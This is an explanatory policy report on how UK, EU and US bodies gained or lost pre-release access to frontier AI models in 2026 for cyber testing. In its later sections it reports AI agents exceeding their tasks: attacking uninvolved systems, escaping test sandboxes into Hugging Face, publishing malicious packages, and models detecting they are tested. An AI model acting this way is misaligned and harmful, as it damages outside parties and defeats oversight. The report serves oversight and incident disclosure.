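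A few weeks later AISI published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates on expert-level exercises of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6, differ by more than the gap between the two leading models, so these results don't establish which is ahead. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

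This second result may have mattered more to governments, because it showed that the ability wasn't limited to one company's restricted model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, governments have to test every strong general-purpose model, including those sold for office work, and not just the models that companies present as dangerous.

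In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exercises | 73% (later comparison: 68.6%) | not reported | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | not solved | 3 of 10 | not solved |

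The jump from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. Two equally good versions with nine successes in twenty attempts between them would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI pointed out that there had been no new release between the two results. A customer or foreign ministry watching for product announcements would have had no reason to look again, but a tester with continuing access to the model could notice the change.

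AISI also used these tests to estimate how quickly models were improving at hacking. It tracks the longest hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. It is unclear by how much, because the models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks took a human eight hours or more.

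AISI says it tracks this to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the NCSC, which turn the results into advice for businesses. With early access, AISI could test a model in March that goes on sale in April, which would give the NCSC an extra month to prepare its advice.

### June: the export-control directive

Mythos 5 followed in early June and, according to Epoch AI, improved modestly on cyber benchmarks. On 12 June a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using it or its sister model, Fable 5. The US government had claimed that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. Washington lifted the controls at the end of the month.

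As worded, the directive also covered AISI, since most employees of a British government body are not US nationals. But AISI often works under separate terms from ordinary customers, and neither side has said publicly whether an exception applied. AISI was running Mythos 5 in July, when the model took unauthorised actions during one of its tests, so any interruption to British testing lasted weeks at most.

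The episode also mattered because it showed that the US government could cut foreigners off from a commercial model within days of its release.

### September: a model that AISI didn't get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It was the first Anthropic model released without AISI testing, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws, could use it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a *Financial Times* report that comparable American organisations got access, and describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

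Anthropic gave no reason. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not link the decision to what AISI had reported about Mythos 5 in the summer. A better clue to the reason is the announcement, which Stan quotes as limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on access for others, in the US and abroad.

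OpenAI was still sharing its models with AISI that week, so whatever kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute did not yet apply to every American developer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within a day Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* discussed AISI's findings on it. AISI could hardly have produced them overnight, so it must have had the model before release. It found that in a minority of cases the model went beyond its task, for instance by attacking uninvolved software projects in simulations, even when the testers had spelled out the limits.

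On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI. It is less clear whether OpenAI withheld any models.

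On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed course. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again. Reuters also reported the change, in a story carried by the *Straits Times*, but neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented.

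| Date in 2026 | Event | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US directive bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | unknown |
| End of June | Washington lifts the controls | AISI runs Mythos 5 in July |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | no test before release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | tested before release |
| 22 September | Launch of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | reportedly no test of Opus 5.5 before release; unclear for the other two |
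| 24 September | *Politico* reports the White House request | new models to wait for US testing |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports the reversal | companies free to share again |
| 23 October | AISI publishes results that include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | access to both |

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Stan and Reuters both describe a request. "Request" is probably the better word, since nobody has pointed to a legal instrument like the one in June. It is harder to establish whether the request prompted Anthropic's restriction, because Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and no account gives the request's date. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government suggests that some understanding existed by 1 September, but it doesn't show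 what the government had asked for, or whether Anthropic would have left AISI out anyway.

### AISI tests Mythos 5.1 after all

AISI eventually ran Mythos 5.1. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put it and seven other models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether a model would attack people who had nothing to do with its task. They ran every model with its cyber filters off and could read its full reasoning, which is more access than ordinary customers get.

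Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3 per cent of the runs, against 60 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so AISI could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues published these results on 23 October without saying when they first had access to Mythos 5.1, which could have been before or after the reversal. They tested the model's conduct rather than its ability to hack when told to, which AISI had measured for Mythos Preview. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October contains no test of Mythos 5.1's hacking ability, though the institute may have run one privately.

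### Washington's two reasons

A senior American official gave *Politico* two reasons for the request. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared new models with partners. The second was that the developers are "American companies", and the policy had been for the United States to review "every new frontier model" first.

The security reason makes most sense for a model like Mythos 5.1, which finds flaws in widely used software. Whoever has it first can find and repair flaws in their own systems before others learn to exploit them, so a government might reasonably want its hospitals and power companies to have a head start. Arguably, each additional organisation with access is also another place from which something can leak. AISI's tests had caused trouble on the live internet that summer, although the White House is not reported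 to have mentioned it.

But it's hard to see how AISI's access would have threatened American systems, since AISI can test a model while the weights stay with the developer. An allied government institute is also an unlikely attacker. If theft is the worry, the companies' own security may be the weak point, and keeping models from AISI would not improve it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that the companies' security is not good enough to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

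The security argument is weaker still for a general commercial model such as Opus 5.5. Once such a model is on sale, anyone can buy access, including criminals, who can start looking for ways around its safeguards on the first day. Delaying AISI's testing until after release therefore gives American defenders no head start over attackers, and it means the British public gets the model before their government has examined it.

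The second reason is partly a fair point about responsibility. The US government has jurisdiction over these companies, would be blamed at home if one of their models caused a disaster, and has its own institute, CAISI, to test them. Few governments would like to learn from a foreign agency that a domestic product is dangerous. This is a reason to let the Americans test a model, and perhaps to let them go first, but it doesn't explain why the British should have to wait until the Americans have finished. Two institutes can test the same model at the same time, as the British and American institutes did in 2024.

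The claim that this was already the policy for every new frontier model is hard to assess. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, so the policy can't have ruled out all British access before release. The US may already have reviewed Astra by then, in which case the official's statement is consistent with AISI's test, and the difference with Mythos 5.1 is timing.

The main difficulty with "America first, then partners" may be timing. The period between finishing a model and releasing it is short, and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If a developer allows ten days for government testing, two institutes working in parallel have ten days each. If CAISI goes first and takes eight days, AISI has two, and if CAISI takes all ten, AISI has none. Testing in sequence can therefore exclude AISI without anyone intending it, unless the developer delays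 the launch.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public", and the British case for early access follows from that role. Britain is exposed to American models whether or not it has tested them, and the NCSC needs evidence before it can give advice. The United States benefits too, because AISI uses its own ranges and elicitation methods and may find flaws that CAISI missed, which the developer can then fix for American customers.

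This is a good argument for letting AISI test, but a somewhat weaker one for letting it test before release, because a result two weeks after launch still helps the NCSC. Even so, developers can change an unreleased model more easily than one that thousands of companies already depend on. And if a warning comes after launch, people will already have been using a model whose dangers nobody in their government had measured.

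### What Britain lost, and what it may have lost

Some of the loss is documented. AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release and, according to press accounts, did not test Opus 5.5 before release either. The institute still lacked Mythos 5.1 when *Politico* published its story on 24 September but had it by 23 October, so it got access between 23 and 52 days after the release. The delay was probably well under 52 days, since the experiments and the writing also took time.

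Measured by AISI's own trend, the delay did little damage. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a fifth (2^(1.3/4.7) ≈ 1.2) in 40 days, the time from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal. An estimate of the frontier that is six weeks old would be too low, but by less than the uncertainty in AISI's estimates.

In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. When a closed model shows a new ability, a government therefore has perhaps four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model, whose safeguards a competent user can remove. A 40-day delay uses up between a fifth and a third of that time. This calculation assumes that the gap stays the same, but it had narrowed since 2025.

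Both figures also rest on the assumption that progress is smooth, which it isn't. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview went from no recorded success on Cooling Tower to 3 in 10, under the same model name. If Mythos 5.1 contained a similar jump, AISI didn't know about it for the six weeks it lacked access. If there was no such jump, AISI missed very little. Britain's inability to tell which was the case was also a loss.

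The rest is inference. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 had a dangerous ability that AISI would have caught and others missed. Nobody has reported an attack in Britain that an earlier test would have prevented. Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organisations, so hardly anyone in Britain could have used it. That limited the immediate danger, but it also meant that American defenders were using the model to find flaws in their own systems while British defenders were not.

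CAISI may also have told AISI what it found, since the 2024 agreement provides for sharing research insights. If so, Britain lost less than the headlines suggested, but it would have had to rely on another government's summary, unable to rerun the test or try a different one.

The interruption was also a loss for Anthropic and its American customers, which the coverage mostly ignored. For two releases, the company went without a tester that knew its models well. It is unknown whether CAISI or private evaluators made up for this.

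### Why a request was enough

No law had given AISI its access, so stopping it in September did not require one. When Anthropic left the institute out, it broke no British rule and, as far as anyone has reported, no contract. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, could acknowledge that the institute lacked access to the model but had no way to demand it.

A developer that refused Washington, on the other hand, would have risked a lot. Anthropic had seen in June that the US government could bar foreigners from its newest models, and that complying could mean switching them off for every paying customer. No report describes a threat in September, but a company will take requests seriously from a government that has recently used such a power. Its board would be unlikely to risk foreign sales to preserve a testing slot for AISI.

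A request is also easier to make than an export-control directive. A directive must define what it covers and have a legal basis, and companies and allies can dispute both. The September request had no published text, no stated end date and no appeal procedure. The public learned of it from unnamed sources. Stan reports that neither company would discuss it with the press and that the White House didn't reply to questions.

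The two institutes had agreed to share access to models, but their agreement didn't protect Britain from this because the request came from a different office, closer to the president. CAISI may have had no say in the request.

A law requiring every developer to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain would have given Britain a stronger position over Opus 5.5. Anthropic would have had to disappoint one of the two governments or postpone the British launch until the Americans were done, and Washington would have had to consider the lost sales. But the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain. Conditions on market entry affect only the models a developer wants to sell in that country, and the models that worry governments most may never be sold there. A British law would achieve even less against an actual export ban.

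The White House restored access after a minister lobbied for it, and a newspaper reported the change. The process was as informal as the one that had removed access. No published document sets out what the two governments agreed, whether American review still comes first, or what would happen with the next model that alarms Washington. The reversal seems to be holding in practice, at least for OpenAI, as AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the model's cyber protections off.

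The British government did not at first become more careful about what it said. Narayan was due to warn in a speech on 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, that leading AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, while President Trump was promoting an accord under which they would largely do so. By December, however, the business secretary was citing the risk of losing overseas technology as a reason not to make testing compulsory. The events of September may have strengthened that worry, though there is no source for this. They could equally have supported the opposite conclusion, that goodwill is too weak to rely on for something a government needs.

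### The agreement with Canada

On 13 October 2026, two days after the news of the reversal, Britain announced a renewed partnership with Canada on AI security, which builds on their agreement from May 2024. The timing may be a coincidence, since such texts take a while to negotiate. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

The first is security standards for AI, which the two countries will develop to be compatible so that each can recognise practices the other has approved.

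Second, they will "enhance information-sharing arrangements" and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. This is more concrete than anything the Network has published. The Five Eyes countries have exchanged secret intelligence for decades, with agreed rules on who may read what, and a report on how someone got past a model's safeguards could be shared the same way. But the text doesn't define which findings count as sensitive reporting or oblige either side to pass them on, so it's unclear whether such reports will be shared.

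The third is technical work between AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They will regularly exchange information on what the newest models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The governments commit only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

Canada probably has more to gain than Britain. AISI has tested many of the leading American models before release, and a regular exchange could give the Canadian institute information it would otherwise get from the newspapers. In return, Britain gets Canadian research, another group of evaluators to check its methods, and a partner in setting standards.

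Canada can't offer a substitute for American access. The leading closed models come from companies in the United States, and the agreement with Canada, unlike the 2024 agreement with Washington, doesn't mention sharing access to models. AISI may not be free to share everything it already has, either. Järviniemi and colleagues had to agree terms with Anthropic on how many researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts of a single incident, and a developer that insists on such limits for its own staff will presumably want a say in what AISI shares with Canada. If Washington repeated its request, the two institutes could still exchange methods, old results and tests of open-weight models, but neither would have the new American model to test.

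## The European Union's wait to test Claude Mythos

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law under which officials can demand access to a model, but it still waited five months to test Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 10 September the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing its successor, Mythos 5. The American export ban in June accounts for only 18 of those 156 days.

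Two EU bodies wanted information about Mythos. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, helps governments prepare for attacks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Of the two, only ENISA is known to have received Mythos, although the AI Office is the one that can legally demand a model.

### Who had the model in April

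Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the first members of Project Glasswing: 12 American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations it didn't name. AISI had the model too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites a *Politico* survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, in which only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model works but couldn't run it. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office already had a regular dialogue with Anthropic, but didn't answer when asked whether that dialogue covered Mythos.

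The Decoder blames the wait on Europe's lack of a technical counterpart to AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in all, but had struggled to hire and to fill senior posts. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, calling the office "an unknown quantity". The lack of a counterpart would explain why Anthropic went to the British first, but it explains less well why the BSI, an established cybersecurity agency, got conversations and no model.

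### Two companies, two offers

OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic. On 11 May the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, before officials had decided which EU body would receive it. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting an offer. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, whether it had requested Mythos, and he avoided the question. The Commission may therefore have caused some of the early delay itself.

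The offer was good publicity for OpenAI while its rival was under pressure, but it was also valuable. AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so a European agency with OpenAI's model could have learned much of what it wanted to know about this class of model. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber as well. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

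In late May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to see Anthropic. Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a final decision on access would probably need US government approval. The White House had just rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, citing security. Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access, according to Quartz (2026). A person familiar with the talks described the American concern as a general worry about sharing Mythos with foreign governments, rather than with Europe in particular, according to CNBC reporting summarised in MEXC's *EU Seeks U.S. Talks Over AI Safety as Anthropic Plans Mythos Rollout* (2026).

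The weekend after the visit, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson told the *Financial Times* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*).

### What held up each stage

| Period in 2026 | Days | Cause of the delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Anthropic limited the release and wanted American clearance | press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
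| 1 to 12 June | 11 | the two sides had not agreed terms or a secure set-up | ENISA confirmed that terms were open |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | US export ban | public record |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | unknown, possibly the terms again | no official explanation |

Nobody has reported whether the US government approved the offer to ENISA before Anthropic made it. Given its stated position, the company presumably believed it had permission. It was already in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models, so it had little reason to risk another for ENISA's sake.

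The terms were difficult for both sides. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the EU first had to set up a framework for "secure access" at its own end. Dubois and Murgia add that the negotiators had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems. If ENISA uses Mythos to check the code of a European police database, for example, that code may pass through servers that an American company controls.

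The ban then interrupted the EU's negotiations over access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", so the EU could hardly expect one. The article also lists ENISA among the organisations that the ban cut off, but ENISA had no tests under way. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

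After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the model, yet ENISA waited another ten weeks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* points to months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* says the reason for the last two months is unknown. Continued American reluctance could also explain the wait. Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine, and in September the White House asked Anthropic to hold new models back from the British. The need for American approval certainly caused 18 days of the delay and probably much of the first 55, but any part it played in the final 72 is a guess.

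ENISA's access is for defensive use only and doesn't include Mythos 5.1, which was nine days old when the Commission made its announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither side has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. If the safeguards are on, ENISA's tests will be a poor measure of the model's capability.

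### What Europeans could judge in the meantime

By late May, Anthropic had given the Commission "extensive information" on Claude Mythos's risks, and anyone could read AISI's published results. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that her office's analysis showed "significant capabilities". LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access by then, so the analysis must have rested on what others had found, which was enough to reach the right general conclusion.

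A bank runs widely used operating systems and browsers, and often also old software that it wrote itself. If Mythos finds a flaw in the widely used software, the maker has to repair it, and the makers in Project Glasswing had the model. A bank in Milan then gets the repair with its next update, whether or not any European has seen Mythos. But the bank can't find out how many flaws are still open, or which systems to shield until the repairs arrive. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month with the Glasswing partners, and that no European institution could see the findings.

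Neither a briefing nor a British test helps a bank with its own software, because nobody outside the bank has examined the code, so somebody has to run the model on it. JPMorgan could do that in April, but European finance ministers were still demanding access for their banks in May, and the European Central Bank called banks together to discuss the danger. ENISA's access in September doesn't fully meet that demand unless the agency tests software for the banks or passes on what it finds.

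A utility could learn more from the British tests. The first version of Mythos Preview failed against AISI's simulated industrial plant, but the newer one succeeded. That was a useful warning for power station operators, though a particular station's ability to withstand an attack depends on its equipment and staff. The tests could not show a ministry whether its security team would notice an attack, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

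| Question | Anthropic's briefing | AISI's published results | One's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model much better at hacking than older ones? | yes, on the company's word | yes, independently | yes |
| Would it find flaws in a bank's own software? | no | no | yes, if the bank supplies the code |
| Could it disrupt a utility's control equipment? | in general terms at most | partly, from one simulated plant | yes, on a realistic replica |
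| Would a ministry's security team notice the attack? | no | no | yes, in an exercise with the team present |

The last column assumes capable testers with enough access, which ENISA may or may not have.

Some officials thought the concern over access to Mythos was excessive. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already fixing their software with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, urged governments not to neglect the basics. Six of the 27 member states had not yet passed a law to implement NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and doing so was more urgent for them than testing Mythos.

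But the wait lasted most of the four to seven months that open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. After that, criminals could download a model similar to the April one.

### The AI Act's powers, step by step

The AI Office could not compel anyone to do anything until 2 August 2026, 117 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Since then it has been able to escalate as follows.

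1. *Notification.* A company must tell the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. This duty has applied since August 2025.
2. *Dialogue.* The office discusses the company's tests and safeguards with it. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the "first tool of choice".
3. *Documents.* Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
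4. *Evaluation.* Under Article 92, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
5. *Measures.* Under Article 93, it can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The fourth step matters most for a case like Mythos. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives two grounds for an evaluation. The office may test a model to check whether the company is obeying the law, but only if the company's documents were insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. On this second ground, the office doesn't have to ask for documents first, but it must consult a board of member-state representatives, and its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the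 possible fines.

The access can be through an API (an interface that lets programs send questions to the model) or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A draft of the detailed rules also covered the model's weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. That would be the deepest kind of access, which few governments have for any closed model.

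Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Article 101 of the Act allows the full 3 per cent for companies that refuse information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for these refusals.

So the AI Office could have sent Anthropic a formal request for Mythos 5 in early August, provided that the Act covers the model. There is no public evidence that it did, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" when ENISA got its access. But in May, Regnier had said that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers began, and ENISA got access within 39 days of the powers taking effect. The prospect of a formal demand may have led Anthropic to agree to a deal on its own terms,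 although it had been negotiating since the spring and might have finished then anyway.

The office also had a practical reason to hold back, since a legal right to a model is of little use if the office can't test it properly. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the office needs to be able to test models' hacking abilities in-house, without relying on developers' assurances.

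### What companies hand over, and who may read it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how a developer can meet its duties under the Act. Each signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework, which describes how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. It also submits a report on each of its most advanced models. The report describes the model, the test results and the reasons for going ahead, and includes a few random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Signatories report serious incidents separately.

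A report of this kind on Mythos would have given the AI Office far more information than a briefing. It would still have been the company's account of its own tests, which the office could question but not repeat. The timing is a bigger problem, because the report is not due until the company places the model on the market. Regnier told Reuters in April that the code obliges signatories to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (quoted in Mobile World Live, 2026). Even if he is right about the duty to assess, a company does not have to send the office a report until the launch.

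Article 78 of the Act protects the information the AI Office receives. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for what they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. This removes one reason for a company to refuse to share information. It also means the office can't simply forward a company's report to a bank or power company that wants it.

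The article still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so the office could tell banks, without sharing the evidence, that a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of flaw. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. It's unclear whether AISI would qualify, because it has no regulatory powers.

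### A model that isn't on the European market

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told *Politico* in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on this exception.

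Project Glasswing looks more like a product with few customers than like research. It listed prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and its members used the model on real software. Anthropic's better argument is that the Act covers models supplied on the EU's market, and Mythos Preview wasn't on that market as long as the known customers were American.

The Act might still cover Mythos, though some arguments for this are weaker than others. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Anthropic might fall under this if it used Mythos to build products it sells to Europeans, but someone would have to show that the use was essential. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, argues that the Act could also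 apply when a developer abroad makes a model's output available in the EU, for instance to its staff there. But that clause covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the AI Office's evaluation powers cover the models underlying them. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would apply even if someone used a model unavailable to Europeans to hack them.

Fable 5 offers a more promising route. Techzine describes it as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, and Anthropic made it widely available again after the export ban. If European customers could buy Fable 5 in August, as seems likely, the underlying model was on the EU market and the AI Office could ask to evaluate it. The office could probably also ask for a version without the filters, since the evaluation is meant to show what the model can do, but no court has ruled on this.

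The AI Office therefore probably couldn't have required a test of Mythos Preview in April, even if its powers had already applied. It probably could have for Mythos 5 from August. It may not be able to do so for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to selected American organisations. Tech Policy Press points out that the Act doesn't require any official assessment before launch, even for a model on general sale. The AI Office can insist on testing a model once Europeans are using it, whereas AISI has often tested models before anyone could buy them, although it has no legal power to insist.

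### Why Anthropic kept the circle small

Anthropic had a good reason not to put Mythos on general sale in April, which was to give defenders a head start. The head start is most useful to software makers. Only Microsoft can repair Windows, so giving Microsoft the model protects a hospital in Lisbon more than giving it to the hospital would. This justifies starting with the big software makers, most of which are American, but it doesn't justify giving the model to an American bank while European banks went without.

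The company also had to consider leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking something dangerous, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 200, roughly the number that Project Glasswing eventually reached, it is 87 per cent. But adding ENISA to the first 50 raises the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, and it adds a tester that works for 27 countries. The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep the list short and choose its members carefully, but it justifies leaving ENISA off only if the agency is much less secure than the companies already there.

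Anthropic could not easily rule that out. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would protect a model in its care, Regnier gave no specifics, and in June the EU still had to build its framework for secure access. The weights would presumably stay with Anthropic, which limited what could leak. A thief could steal a login, but the company could cancel it. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws in European systems would be worse, because nobody could take it back. OpenAI faced much the same risk with its own models and decided to accept it.

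The Commission is now working with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which the EU's Joint Research Centre is helping to build and which should be ready by the end of 2026.

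## The AI incidents of summer 2026 and who was told

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents under test had attacked people or computer systems outside the test. A government with access to a model can repeat another organisation's test of it, but it can learn about an accident in another organisation's laboratory only if the people there notice and report it. The three organisations reported these incidents in public posts, which is probably how most governments found out.

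### Hugging Face, and the search that followed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and datasets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted the company to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July, it announced three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Each time, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

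In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security firm's database. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

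The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January, and nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

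OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents, and preparing for an outside investigator led it to find a fourth. This is unusually direct evidence that incident reports are useful to others. Järviniemi and colleagues cite reports of later incidents involving Meta and Google models, and OpenAI notices about two further incidents in September.

The September post also corrected the one from July. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have inferred so much from what the model wrote about itself. A ministry that read only the July post could have concluded that better network settings would solve the problem.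 The September post gave governments reason to worry about the model too, which is why they need later corrections as well as early warnings. Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

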